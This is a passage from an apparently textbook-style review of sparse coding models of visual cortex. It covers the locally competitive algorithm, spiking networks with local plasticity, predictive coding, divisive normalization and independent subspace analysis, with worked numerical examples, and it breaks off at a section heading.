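Berkes and colleagues' anesthesia experiment was hard to interpret because it is unclear how isoflurane affects the connections through which V1 neurons might compete. Sparse coding needs some competition, since independent filters would describe the same edge many times. In their 1996 simulations, Olshausen and Field found the coefficients with a general-purpose numerical method, which tells us little about how neurons could be wired to find them. Later models compute the coefficients with circuits of simple units, and we can use these circuits to predict how one neuron affects another.

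### The locally competitive algorithm

In 2008, Christopher Rozell, Don Johnson, Richard Baraniuk and Bruno Olshausen proposed the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a network with one unit for each dictionary element. A unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and an output aᵢ, comparable to its firing rate. The output is the coefficient of the unit's element. If coefficients can't be negative, it is

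aᵢ = max(uᵢ − λ, 0)

so a unit is silent until its state passes the threshold λ.

The rest of the network follows from the sparse coding cost. With the absolute-value penalty and elements of length 1, the slope of the cost for an active coefficient is

∂E/∂aᵢ = −bᵢ + aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ + λ

As before, bᵢ is the match between element i and the image, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between elements i and j. For an active unit, aᵢ + λ equals uᵢ. Moving the state against the slope therefore gives

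τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ

The unit integrates its input bᵢ and leaks at a rate proportional to its state. Only other active units inhibit it, each in proportion to its own output and to the overlap between the two units' dictionary elements. The time constant τ sets how fast the state changes.

When the states stop changing, the slope of the cost with respect to each active unit's activity is zero. For a silent unit, uᵢ is the match between its element and the residual. This match is at most λ, so activating the unit would raise the penalty at least as much as it reduced the error. With this penalty, any code that meets both conditions has the lowest possible cost, so the network solves the inference problem exactly.

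In the earlier two-pixel example, the elements are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the image is (1, 1) and λ is 0.1. The inputs to the three units are 1, 1 and 1.414. The first two elements do not overlap, and each overlaps the third by 0.707. If all states start at zero, the outputs change over time as follows.

| Time (in units of τ) | First and second outputs (each) | Third output | Brightness of each reconstructed pixel |
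|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| 35 | 0 | 1.314 | 0.93 |

The network reaches the best code, (0, 0, 1.314), but slowly. After 3 time constants the reconstruction is nearly as good as it will get, but all three units are still active. After that, the network moves toward the sparse code only because its penalty is lower than that of equally accurate mixtures. The first two units become inactive after about 30 time constants. If τ is 10 milliseconds, that takes 300 milliseconds, about as long as the eyes usually rest on one point. Doubling λ would reduce the time to about 13 time constants but make the code less accurate.

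### Why V1 can't run this network as it stands

The LCA's units inhibit one another directly, but most cortical neurons, including those that send V1's output to other areas, are excitatory. By a rule called Dale's law, a neuron either excites its targets or inhibits them, so an excitatory simple cell can inhibit another only through an inhibitory cell.

Inhibition between units i and j must also be equally strong in both directions, and its strength must equal the overlap between their dictionary elements. But a synapse between two neurons has no access to their receptive fields, which keep changing during learning.

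Learning the dictionary raises a similar problem. The 1996 rule changes each weight in proportion to the residual at that pixel, which depends on the outputs and weights of all the other active units. Real synapses presumably change according to local information, such as the activity of the two cells they connect.

Finally, LCA units exchange graded values continuously, whereas neurons send spikes. If a neuron fires only once or twice during a glance, its spikes approximate a continuous output crudely.

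### Learning with local signals

Peter Földiák gave a partial answer in 1990, before the 1996 model. He described a network of on-off units with three learning rules. Connections from the input strengthen when input and unit are active together. Inhibition between two units strengthens when they are active together more often than chance (anti-Hebbian learning). Each unit also adjusts its threshold to stay active for a fixed share of the inputs. Földiák trained 16 units on 8 × 8 grids containing random combinations of horizontal and vertical lines. Each unit came to respond to one of the 16 lines, although most grids contained two or more.

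SAILnet applies the same scheme to natural images and spiking neurons. Its neurons charge up, leak, and fire when they reach a threshold. After each image, the rules in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* are

ΔWᵢₘ = α(nᵢnₘ − p²)

ΔQᵢₖ = βnᵢ(Xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ)

Δθᵢ = γ(nᵢ − p)

Here nᵢ is the number of spikes neuron i fired, Wᵢₘ is the inhibition between neurons i and m, Qᵢₖ is the weight from pixel k with brightness Xₖ, and θᵢ is the threshold. The target rate p was 0.05 spikes per image, and α, β and γ are learning rates.

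If two neurons fire independently at the target rate, the average of nᵢnₘ is p² and the inhibition between them stays the same. If their receptive fields overlap, they fire together more often and the inhibition grows, without either synapse needing information about the fields. The rule is the same in both directions, so weights that start out symmetric remain symmetric.

The rule for Q leaves out the other neurons' contributions to the reconstruction. On average, the missing term is the sum of ⟨nᵢnⱼ⟩Qⱼₖ over the other neurons j. Once inhibition has removed the correlations, this sum equals p² times the sum of those neurons' weights from pixel k. If p is low and positive and negative weights mostly cancel, the missing term is small and the local rule approximates the nonlocal one. A sparse, decorrelated code is therefore easier to learn with local rules, which may be another reason for the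 brain to use such a code.

The trained network had 1,536 neurons for patches of 256 pixels. Each patch produced about 75 spikes on average, and adding up the fields of the neurons that fired gave a recognizable but imperfect copy of the image. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* compares field shapes using Gabor fits to 299 model neurons and 116 of 250 macaque cells. The other 134 macaque cells were left out because the fit failed. The model's shapes cover the whole range of the macaque shapes, which is a weaker result than matching their proportions.

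SAILnet also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on receptive fields. The strengths of its inhibitory connections have a roughly lognormal distribution, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. When the model appeared in 2011, physiologists had found such a distribution for excitatory connections in rat V1 but had not measured the distribution for inhibitory ones.

### Separate inhibitory cells

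SAILnet still breaks Dale's law. King, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Inhibitory interneurons decorrelate excitatory cells to drive sparse code formation*, gave this kind of model a separate population of inhibitory neurons. In a shorter 2012 report, *Inhibitory interneurons enable sparse code formation in a spiking circuit model*, adding inhibitory cells to a network trained on 8 × 8 patches made the excitatory cells' receptive fields more diverse. The excitatory cells also became less correlated, which reduced the reconstruction error.

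The two-pixel example shows why a few inhibitory cells can serve many excitatory ones. Suppose one inhibitory cell per pixel adds up the active units' contributions to that pixel. In the final code, each inhibitory cell outputs 0.929, the brightness of its pixel in the reconstruction. If each cell inhibits every unit in proportion to that unit's weight for the pixel, the first unit receives an input of 1 and inhibition of 0.929, which leaves a state of 0.071, as in the LCA. The third unit now inhibits itself by 1.314 through the two cells, so it has to excite itself by the same amount. Elements with negative weights complicate the arrangement, because some interactions must then be excitatory.

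The overlaps between elements have no more dimensions than the images do, however large the dictionary is. *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models* uses this kind of low-dimensional structure to add inhibitory cells to the LCA. In *Optimal E:I ratio for coding fidelity*, a sparse coding model with a fixed total number of neurons described its inputs best when it had about six excitatory cells per inhibitory cell. That is within the range of anatomical ratios that modelers cite, from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1 in Zhu and Rozell (2012), *Biologically realistic excitatory and inhibitory cell properties emerge from a sparse coding network*.

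*Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation from a biologically-grounded spiking neural network* (Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) combines more of these biological constraints in one model. The network has 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spiking neurons, all connected to one another. It also receives spikes from 512 simulated LGN cells, half responding to light and half to dark. All synapses change according to spike timing. Those between excitatory cells follow the triplet rule that Brito and Gerstner analyzed, and the others strengthen when the two cells fire close together in time, in either order.

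After training on natural images, the neurons had varied Gabor-like receptive fields and responded selectively. Whenever a neuron's excitatory input rose, its inhibitory input rose with it, even over short times. This balance limits firing to moments when excitation briefly exceeds inhibition, and the neurons' spikes became less correlated.

Ruslim and colleagues describe sparseness and balance as emergent because no plasticity rule in their model minimizes a sparse coding objective. But they set a target firing rate for each neuron and used balanced network theory to choose limits on total synaptic weights, so the low average activity and some of the balance are built in. The result is better evidence that plausible plasticity rules can coexist with a sparse code than that they produce one on their own. The model also has fewer cortical neurons than LGN cells, unlike V1.

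Spiking networks can also become selective in other ways. In *Sparse Coding and Temporal Pattern Learning Co-Mediated by Dual Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an eight-layer network and removed either its inhibitory connections or its neurons' adaptation, the gradual drop in firing during steady input. Adaptation contributed more to lifetime sparseness than inhibition did. Their inputs were random spike trains with different rates, so the result may not hold for images, but it is another reason not to infer competition from sparseness alone.

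### Do similar neurons suppress each other?

In these circuits, making one neuron fire should suppress neurons with overlapping elements. Chettih and Harvey (2019) came close to testing this directly in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*. They used light to trigger spikes in a single excitatory neuron in layer 2/3 of V1 while awake mice viewed stimuli, and measured the effect on its neighbors with calcium imaging.

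On average, the stimulated neuron suppressed the others, and it suppressed similarly tuned neurons more than dissimilarly tuned ones. The population's response to its preferred stimulus fell by about 2 percent, a small change, but one caused by a single cell among thousands. Because the experimenters caused the extra spikes, shared input can't explain the effect, though it can explain ordinary correlations between cells. This is the best direct evidence so far that V1 neurons compete in the way sparse coding requires.

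It does not confirm the model's exact rule, because two elements can have similar tuning without overlapping strongly. Two broad Gabor filters with the same position, orientation and frequency overlap strongly if their stripes line up. If the stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, the overlap is close to zero, and the LCA predicts hardly any direct inhibition. At half a cycle, the overlap is negative and the LCA predicts excitation. To test the rule, experimenters would have to compare the measured influence with the overlap of the two receptive fields.

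Similarly tuned excitatory neurons in layer 2/3 have stronger and more frequent excitatory connections with one another, which some researchers have proposed amplify shared responses. These neurons can still suppress one another overall if they also share inhibitory cells. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* (2021) describes a model that learned such groups of excitatory and inhibitory cells. In a simulation of Chettih and Harvey's experiment, similarly tuned neurons in the model were suppressed.

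Experiments that stimulate several neurons at once give more complicated results. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* (2024) reports broad suppression with some activation nearby, and much less suppression between similar neurons than Chettih and Harvey found. One explanation it gives is that stimulating ten neurons may have a different effect from stimulating one, because most cortical synapses are weak. The studies also differed in how close a neighbor could be to a stimulated neuron and still be counted, and Chettih and Harvey's mice were viewing stimuli at the time. The effect also depended on how close together the stimulated neurons were, which experiments on single neurons can't test.

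*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) tested more than 1,000 groups of similarly tuned neurons in 15 mice, without visual input. The same circuit could suppress or activate other neurons with that tuning, depending on the group's size. In ferrets, *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex* reports a switch between amplification and competition as the visual input changes.

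The standard LCA has no such switch, because the overlap between two active units sets the sign of their direct effect on each other, and contrast can change only its size. Indirect effects through other units could change sign, but nobody seems to have worked out whether they would reproduce these results. Competition between similar neurons therefore appears to be only one of V1's modes of operation, and a circuit that only performs sparse inference would be too simple a model of V1.

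### How competition produces surround effects

Competition can explain why stimuli outside a cell's classical receptive field change its response. In the two-pixel example, extending the light from the first pixel to the second silences the first unit, because the third element fits the longer bar better. Similarly, some V1 cells, called end-stopped cells, respond less when a bar grows beyond a certain length.

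Zhu and Rozell (2013) used the LCA to simulate many experiments on such effects. They learned a four-times overcomplete dictionary from whitened natural images and recorded from 72 units whose receptive fields were well inside the image patch. All the main simulations used the same settings.

In the end-stopping test, a bar grew from 1 to 16 pixels, and the network settled at each length. Some units responded most to a bar of middle length, as end-stopped cells do. As the bar grew beyond such a unit's receptive field, the unit's direct input leveled off, but the inhibition it received kept growing. This inhibition came mostly from units whose receptive fields overlapped that unit's and lay along the same line.

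They used drifting gratings to study surround suppression, in which the response falls as a patch of grating grows. As in recordings from cats, most model units showed little suppression, and suppression in the rest ranged fairly evenly from weak to strong. The patch size that produced the strongest response was also larger at low contrast, probably because competing units respond more weakly to a faint grating and inhibit the target unit less, so its response can keep growing as the patch grows.

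A surround with the cell's preferred orientation suppressed the cell most, because units tuned to that orientation overlap more with the target. A surround at right angles had little effect, or raised the response when the central patch was slightly too large. In cross-orientation suppression, a second grating lies on top of the preferred one, at right angles to it. The resulting plaid produced a weaker response than the preferred grating alone, in both the model and cats. Zhu and Rozell don't trace how the model produces this effect.

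| Measure | Recordings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred size at low contrast, relative to high contrast (mean) | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Difference in suppression index between low and high contrast (mean) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Strongest response with a surround, relative to the center alone, at high contrast (median) | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| The same at low contrast (median) | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Response to a plaid, relative to one grating, at low contrast (mean) | 0.11 | 0.59 |
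| The same at high contrast (mean) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The model reproduces the direction of the effects, but several are much too weak. At low contrast, the second grating in a plaid removed 89 percent of the response in cats and 41 percent in the model, though Zhu and Rozell call the plaid discrepancy small. They suspect it arises because real neurons' responses saturate, or level off, at high contrast, while the model's keep rising. If so, sparse coding would account for only part of the effect.

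The fit to V1 also depends on how long the network runs on each frame. For a drifting grating, it had about a thirtieth of a second per frame. Membrane time constants are at least 10 milliseconds, so this is at most about 3 time constants, and in the two-pixel example all three units were still active at that point. When Zhu and Rozell let the network settle fully, an unrealistically large share of units became completely suppressed. So the network's code fits V1 better before it reaches the minimum of the sparse coding objective. This supports the LCA as a description of the dynamics but weakens the claim that V1's responses are optimal sparse codes.

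With other settings, the model reproduced recordings that conflict with the ones above, such as a macaque study in which most cells showed suppression. Zhu and Rozell suggest that λ might vary with species or anesthesia. That is possible, but a variable λ makes the model harder to refute unless someone can measure λ independently.

The model also covers only short distances, because its units affect each other directly only if their fields overlap, and the patches were only 16 pixels wide. According to *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects and predicts laminar neural dynamics* (2019), most of the effects seen in experiments come from stimuli that extend far beyond the recorded cell's field, so competition between overlapping units can explain only a small part of them. The paper argues that a sparse coding model needs direct interactions between cells whose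 fields do not overlap.

### Predictive coding as an alternative

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard offered another explanation of surround effects in 1999. In their hierarchical model, a higher visual area predicts the activity of the area below and sends it the prediction through feedback connections. Some neurons in the lower area signal the difference between the input and the prediction, and only this error travels forward. Rao and Ballard called this predictive coding, a term Srinivasan and colleagues had already used for the fly's eye, where the prediction came from neighboring receptors.

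Rao and Ballard trained the model on natural images, in which a short piece of contour is usually part of a longer one. The higher level therefore predicted long bars better than short ones, so error neurons in the lower level responded strongly to a short bar and weakly to a long one, as end-stopped cells do. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback, the end-stopping disappeared.

This sounds very different from competition, but for a single layer the arithmetic can be identical. Writing Î for the reconstruction, one can rearrange the LCA's equation as

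τ duᵢ/dt = φᵢ · (I − Î) + aᵢ − uᵢ

The first term is the match between the element and the error. A circuit could have neurons that compute the error and pass it to the coefficient units, or the coefficient units could inhibit one another. Both circuits would arrive at the same code, so sparse coding and predictive coding are compatible. Zhu and Rozell note that predictive coding models need an added sparsity constraint to learn realistic receptive fields. They also say that the predictive coding model PC/BC reproduces nearly all the surround effects that their own model does, though it had not been shown to reproduce the variety among cells.

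Predictive coding and the LCA differ in what the suppressed neurons represent. With the image (1, 1), the third coefficient rises to 1.314 while the error in each pixel falls from 1 to 0.071. An error neuron should therefore fire less as the rest of the circuit represents the image more accurately, while a neuron that represents the chosen element should keep firing. Predictive coding requires both kinds of neuron in the cortex, while the LCA needs only the second kind plus inhibitory cells.

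Chettih and Harvey's result does not distinguish between them. If the stimulated cell represents an element, its extra spikes enlarge the prediction and reduce the error that reaches similar cells, so predictive coding also implies suppression. If the stimulated cell instead signals an error about a feature, its spikes should excite the cells that represent that feature. Experimenters would need to identify the type of cell before stimulating it.

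Feedback gives a clearer test, at least for Rao and Ballard's version of predictive coding, in which end-stopping comes from a higher area. In the LCA, end-stopping arises within V1 and should survive without feedback. Klink, Dagnino and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct Feedforward and Feedback Effects of Microstimulation in Visual Cortex*, stimulated V4, a higher area, with small electric currents and found only reductions in V1 firing. When the stimulation suppressed V4, V1 also distinguished less well between a figure and its background. Feedback that reduces firing fits predictive coding, and the loss of figure-ground signals shows that some context effects in V1 depend on higher areas. But figure-ground separation involves much larger distances than Zhu and Rozell simulated. The decisive test would compare the same V1 cells' responses to short and long bars with and without feedback.

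## What dependencies remain between sparse components?

Sparse coding and ICA both treat the components of an image as independent, but Olshausen suspected that no linear code could make the components of natural images fully independent. Measurements of filter responses support his suspicion.

In *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) applied pairs of oriented filters to photographs. The filters in one pair differed in orientation by 45 degrees and were 4 pixels apart. For each output value of one filter, the researchers made a histogram of the other filter's outputs at the same places in the image. The average of the second output stayed near zero whatever the first was, so the two were uncorrelated. If they were also independent, all the histograms would be identical, but the spread of the second output grew with the magnitude of the first.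 Placed side by side, the histograms form a bow tie shape, narrow in the middle and wide at both ends.

Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) report in *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization* that the effect is strongest for filters with similar positions, orientations and scales, and that it persists with filters optimized for independence. White noise does not produce it, so it comes from the images, not the filters.

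The likely cause is local contrast. An edge or a corner excites several filters at nearby positions, orientations and scales. The signs of their outputs depend on the exact position and shape of the edge, so on average the outputs are uncorrelated. But doubling the edge's contrast doubles all the outputs, and in a patch of clear sky they are all small. A large output therefore makes large outputs from nearby filters more likely, without indicating their sign.

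### A shared multiplier

Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, described this with a model called the Gaussian scale mixture. Each coefficient in a group is

xᵢ = √z · uᵢ

The u's are jointly Gaussian. The multiplier z is a positive random number, independent of the u's, that all coefficients in the group share. It stands for something like local contrast.

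Suppose the u's are independent with variance 1. Then the average of x₁x₂ is the average of z times the average of u₁u₂, which is zero, so the coefficients are uncorrelated. But their squares are correlated, with a covariance equal to the variance of z, and this produces the bow tie. The varying multiplier also produces the heavy tails, because the kurtosis of each coefficient is 3⟨z²⟩/⟨z⟩², which exceeds the Gaussian value of 3 whenever z varies.

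For example, if z is 0.2 in half of the image and 1.8 in the other half, the kurtosis is 4.9. When x₁ is 0, it more likely came from the low-contrast half, and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.77. When x₁ is 2, it almost certainly came from the high-contrast half, and the standard deviation of x₂ rises to 1.34.

If we knew z, dividing every coefficient by √z would recover the u's, which are independent. We have to estimate it instead. Given z, the log-probability of N coefficients is

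−(N/2) log z − Σ xᵢ²/(2z) + constant

which is highest at ẑ = Σ xᵢ²/N, the average of the squared coefficients. Dividing by √ẑ removes the shared changes in scale, up to the error of the estimate. The typical error is √(2/N) of the true value, or 20 percent with 50 coefficients.

Some dependence remains even after dividing by √ẑ. With only two coefficients, the squares of the results always add up to 2, so each result determines the size of the other. A larger group weakens this constraint and improves the estimate, but only if its members share a multiplier. Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan, in *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, use the term "assignment problem" for working out which coefficients share a multiplier.

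### Dividing by the neighbors' activity

Physiologists already had a model with this kind of division. In 1992, David Heeger proposed divisive normalization, in which the pooled activity of other neurons divides a V1 neuron's drive, to explain why responses level off at high contrast. Schwartz and Simoncelli derived a version of it from image statistics. Their model response is

Rᵢ = Lᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ Lⱼ²)

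where Lᵢ is the output of filter i, the Lⱼ are the outputs of its neighbors, and the weights wⱼᵢ and the constant σ² are positive. The denominator is the variance of Lᵢ that the neighbors' outputs predict. To fit the weights, they treated Lᵢ as Gaussian with this variance and found the values that made the outputs on ten photographs most probable. Neighbors that predict the size of Lᵢ well receive large weights.

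A simpler version shows the effect on contrast. It divides each of two coefficients by √(0.01 + x₁² + x₂²), which weights both equally and keeps their signs.

| Coefficients | Divisor | Normalized coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5.001 | (0.600, 0.800) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.510 | (0.588, 0.784) |
| (0.03, 0.04) | 0.112 | (0.268, 0.358) |

The pairs (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) differ tenfold in contrast but by only 2 percent after normalization. The ratio between the two coefficients stays the same throughout, so the code keeps the pattern but loses nearly all information about its contrast. In the last row, the constant 0.01 dominates the divisor, which keeps very faint inputs from producing strong responses.

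Schwartz and Simoncelli then compared the full model with recordings from V1. In one macaque cell, a grating around the receptive field weakened the response to a grating inside it, and the effect was much stronger when the two were parallel than when they were at right angles. The model reproduces this because edges in photographs tend to continue along smooth contours, which gives neighbors with the same orientation larger weights. Earlier normalization models weighted all neurons equally and would predict the same suppression from both surrounds. The model also reproduces a cell's preference for smaller gratings at high contrast, because at low contrast σ² dominates the denominator and the neighbors have little effect.

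The fit is impressive because the weights come from photographs rather than the recordings, but it is only qualitative. Schwartz and Simoncelli showed individual example cells, chose σ to match the sensitivity of each, and rescaled the model's largest response. They also acknowledge that their model only suppresses responses, whereas some experiments have found that surrounding stimuli strengthen them.

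Wainwright and colleagues used the same approach to explain adaptation, the change in a neuron's responses after prolonged exposure to a stimulus. If the contrast of all stimuli doubles, the best σ doubles and the weights stay the same, so a neuron needs twice the contrast to give the same response. If two filters' outputs become more dependent, the weight between them rises, which lowers the level at which responses saturate. This model gives a specific form to Barlow's 1961 prediction that recoding would change with the probabilities of stimuli.

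### More independence than ICA

Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, asked how much dependence a nonlinear step can remove. They started from distributions whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, a class that includes Gaussian scale mixtures. Whitening turns the ellipses into circles, or spheres in higher dimensions. Rotating the filters then leaves the distribution of their outputs unchanged. After whitening, ICA can only choose a rotation, so it can't reduce the dependence further.

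The Gaussian is the only spherical distribution whose components are independent. Radial Gaussianization therefore keeps the direction of each whitened vector and changes its length r to

g(r) = F_χ⁻¹(F(r))

where F is the cumulative distribution of the lengths in the data and F_χ is that of the lengths of Gaussian vectors with the same number of dimensions. A vector longer than 90 percent of the others, for example, receives the length that 90 percent of Gaussian vectors fall below. If the data are spherical, the result is exactly Gaussian and its components are independent.

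Lyu and Simoncelli tested this on photographs after subtracting the local average brightness. For pairs of nearby pixels, PCA reduced the mutual information by about 20 percent, and ICA did no better. Radial Gaussianization removed nearly all of it for pairs less than 16 pixels apart. At greater distances it could make pixels more dependent, because distant pixels are already almost independent and forcing a common scale on them introduces a dependence. Its advantage also shrank for larger blocks of pixels.

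Divisive normalization approximates radial Gaussianization. On blocks of 5 × 5 pixels from one photograph, it reduced the multi-information by 0.17 bits per coefficient, compared with 0.26 for radial Gaussianization. The reduction is smaller partly because the length of the normalized vector levels off as the input vector gets longer, whereas the lengths of Gaussian vectors have no upper limit.

These results challenge the linear models. Eichhorn and colleagues had also found that shared contrast explains more of the remaining structure than oriented filters do. If the aim is independence, the nonlinear step matters more than the choice of filters, at least within small patches.

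The results also show that a filter can have heavy-tailed outputs without isolating a rare feature. In a Gaussian scale mixture with Gaussian u's, every filter has heavy-tailed outputs because the contrast varies. Lyu and Simoncelli cite a 1996 finding by Baddeley that filters with random weights, adjusted to sum to zero, have heavy-tailed outputs on natural images. If images were sums of many independent sources, these outputs would be close to Gaussian.

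But contrast cannot be the whole explanation. If a single multiplier for each patch accounted for everything, all filters would have the same kurtosis. In Bell and Sejnowski's experiment, ICA filter outputs had more than twice the excess kurtosis of ZCA filter outputs on the same images. Lyu and Simoncelli also found that kurtosis varied somewhat more with direction than it would in a spherical distribution. They concede that their method no longer explains oriented receptive fields, since the usual whitening filters are round. They attribute radial Gaussianization to the retina, and report preliminary signs that ICA or sparse coding can still learn oriented filters from its output.

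A single multiplier also fits small regions better than whole images. *Modeling Multiscale Subbands of Photographic Images with Fields of Gaussian Scale Mixtures* (Lyu and Simoncelli, 2009) therefore lets the multiplier vary across the image, with nearby values correlated. In samples from this model, single coefficients and pairs of coefficients have statistics similar to those in photographs.

### Can a sparsity penalty produce normalization?

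Normalization might not need a separate mechanism if sparse coding already implied it. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, explored this with a two-layer predictive coding network that minimizes the sparse coding cost. When the network settles, every active unit satisfies

φᵢ · (I − Î) = H(aᵢ)

where H is the slope of the sparsity penalty, including its weight λ. Lian and Burkitt call H a homeostasis function, because it regulates each unit's activity according to its current level.

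With one input x, one unit and a connection weight of 1, the condition becomes x − a = H(a). Divisive normalization for a single neuron gives

a = γxⁿ / (ρⁿ + xⁿ)

where γ is the highest possible response, ρ is the input that produces half of it, and n sets the steepness of the curve. Solving for x and subtracting a gives the penalty slope that makes the two models identical:

H(a) = ρ(γ/a − 1)^(−1/n) − a, for a < γ

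With γ = 3, ρ = 2 and n = 2, an input of 2 produces a response of 1.5, which requires a slope of 0.5 at that response. An input of 10 produces a response of 2.88, which requires a slope of 7.12. The slope goes to infinity as the response approaches 3.

This result is exact but weak, because the same subtraction yields a suitable H for any response curve that rises steadily with the input. Sparse coding can therefore accommodate saturation but does not predict it. For networks with many neurons, Lian and Burkitt show that a normalized neuron's response to a fixed pattern still follows a curve of this form as contrast changes. But γ and ρ then depend on the pattern and on the other neurons' weights, and Lian and Burkitt have no formula for an equivalent H.

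The equivalence fails for a dictionary of two elements that don't overlap, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the image changes from (3, 0) to (3, 4), the first coefficient stays the same under any penalty that treats each coefficient separately, but normalization with the constant 0.01 lowers it from 1.00 to 0.60. Schwartz and Simoncelli found the bow tie in filters that don't overlap, so a separate penalty on each coefficient leaves that dependence in place. In a larger dictionary, other units that overlap both elements could make one coefficient affect the other, but that effect need not act like division by contrast.

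Lian and Burkitt also trained their network on 16 × 16 patches from ten natural images, with non-negative coefficients. They designed an H that rises gently at low activity, which helps the network learn features, and very steeply at high activity, which limits responses. The network learned Gabor-like fields. Lian and Burkitt tested 37 units with well-fitted fields near the middle of the patch, using gratings of increasing contrast. With this and three other versions of H, the response curves varied in shape much as curves from cat V1 do. When they removed H after training, responses rose linearly with contrast, so the saturation came from H and not from competition between units.

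This addresses a limitation of Zhu and Rozell's model, whose responses did not saturate. But the simulations used only one grating at a time, at the preferred orientation or a different one. They do not show that the network reproduces suppression by a second grating, or that its coefficients are less dependent on one another than those of ordinary sparse coding.

### Supplement or replacement?

Normalization can't replace sparse inference, because division can weaken a response but can't set it to zero when another element explains the image better. In the earlier two-pixel example, normalizing the matches of 1, 1 and 1.414 with the constant 0.01 gives about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.71. All three units remain active, whereas sparse inference keeps only the third.

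Divisive normalization may replace competition during learning. Willmore and colleagues trained 256 model neurons with the BCM rule on 64 photographs. When the neurons learned separately, many settled on nearly the same receptive field, usually a long one with the same orientation. When the model divided each neuron's response by the summed squared activity of all the neurons, their preferred orientations became much more varied. The constants in the normalization formula needed some tuning, since poorly matched values produced unoriented fields or noise.

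The evidence therefore favors normalization as a supplement to sparse coding. Normalization accounts for shared contrast, which sparse coding with independent coefficients does not model, while sparse inference determines which of several overlapping features describe the image. Both predict surround suppression, so observing it alone does not show which one V1 uses. A better test would use a surround that changes contrast but contains no features that could also explain the center.

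The Gaussian scale mixture does not always imply suppression either. *Image denoising using scale mixtures of Gaussians in the wavelet domain* uses it to recover coefficients from noisy images. If the noise variance is 1 and we know z, the best estimate of a coefficient is its noisy value times z/(z + 1). For a noisy value of 1, the estimate is 0.17 when z is 0.2 and 0.64 when z is 1.8. Active neighbors make a high z more likely, so they should raise the estimate. They lower the response only if the neuron represents u, the coefficient relative to local contrast. If this model applies to V1, the suppression that physiologists usually find suggests that many neurons there represent relative values.

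## Does sparse coding explain complex cells, V2 and texture?

A complex cell responds to a grating of its preferred orientation wherever the stripes fall, and no linear filter can do this. Shifting a grating by half a cycle turns it into its negative, and negating an image negates a linear filter's response. A linear filter that responded equally to both gratings would therefore have a response of zero to each.

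Sparse inference is nonlinear, but it doesn't remove the problem. If the penalty treats positive and negative coefficients alike, the objective has the same value for the image I with code a as for −I with code −a. The best code for −I is therefore the negative of the best code for I, so every coefficient still depends on phase.

The model of a complex cell that sums two squared filter outputs, known as the energy model, removes this dependence.

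| Phase of the grating | First filter | Second filter | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The energy model describes complex cells well, but the modeler has to choose the pair of filters and the squaring. Could an algorithm learn such pairs from photographs?

### Making groups of filters sparse

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, proposed independent subspace analysis (ISA), which divides ICA's filters into groups and makes the groups sparse instead of the single filters. With sᵢ for the output of filter i, a typical penalty is

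Σⱼ √(Σ sᵢ²)

where the inner sum runs over the filters in group j. Each square root is the response of one model complex cell.

With four filters in two groups, the outputs (1, 1 | 0, 0) and (1, 0 | 1, 0) both have a penalty of 2 under the ordinary sum of absolute values. Under the group penalty, the first has a penalty of only 1.41 because both active filters are in the same group. Learning therefore groups filters that tend to be active together. In photographs, these are filters whose outputs are uncorrelated but have magnitudes that grow and shrink together, which is the dependence that produces the bow tie. Within a group, the penalty no longer favors concentrating activity in one filter, since (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same penalty.

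*Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images* trained 40 groups of four filters on 16 × 16 patches from wildlife photographs, reduced to 160 dimensions. The filters in a group had about the same orientation and frequency and lay close together, but their phases differed considerably. The group's response was therefore selective for orientation, insensitive to phase, and somewhat tolerant of shifts in position. Groups of four tolerated shifts much better than groups of two. The patches came from random places, so the model needed no information about how images change over time.

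This is an advance on ICA, though the squaring and the group size are still assumptions. ISA also shares one of ICA's failures. Hunter and Hibbard trained 200 groups of two filters on 500,000 pairs of patches from stereo photographs. Only a minority of the resulting units discriminated depth well, and unlike V1 cells, they detected only features on the horopter, the set of points whose images fall on corresponding places in the two eyes.

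Topographic ICA uses the same idea with overlapping groups. Hyvärinen and Hoyer placed the filters on a grid whose opposite edges join and made every 3 × 3 neighborhood a group. After training, neighboring filters tended to be active together, while distant filters were nearly independent. Orientation, frequency and position changed gradually across the grid, but phase varied widely between neighbors, so each neighborhood could act as a complex cell. One objective therefore produces both complex cells and something like the orientation maps of cats and monkeys. But rodents have complex cells without an orderly orientation map, so the two need not come from the same principle in the brain.

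### Encoding the covariance of a patch

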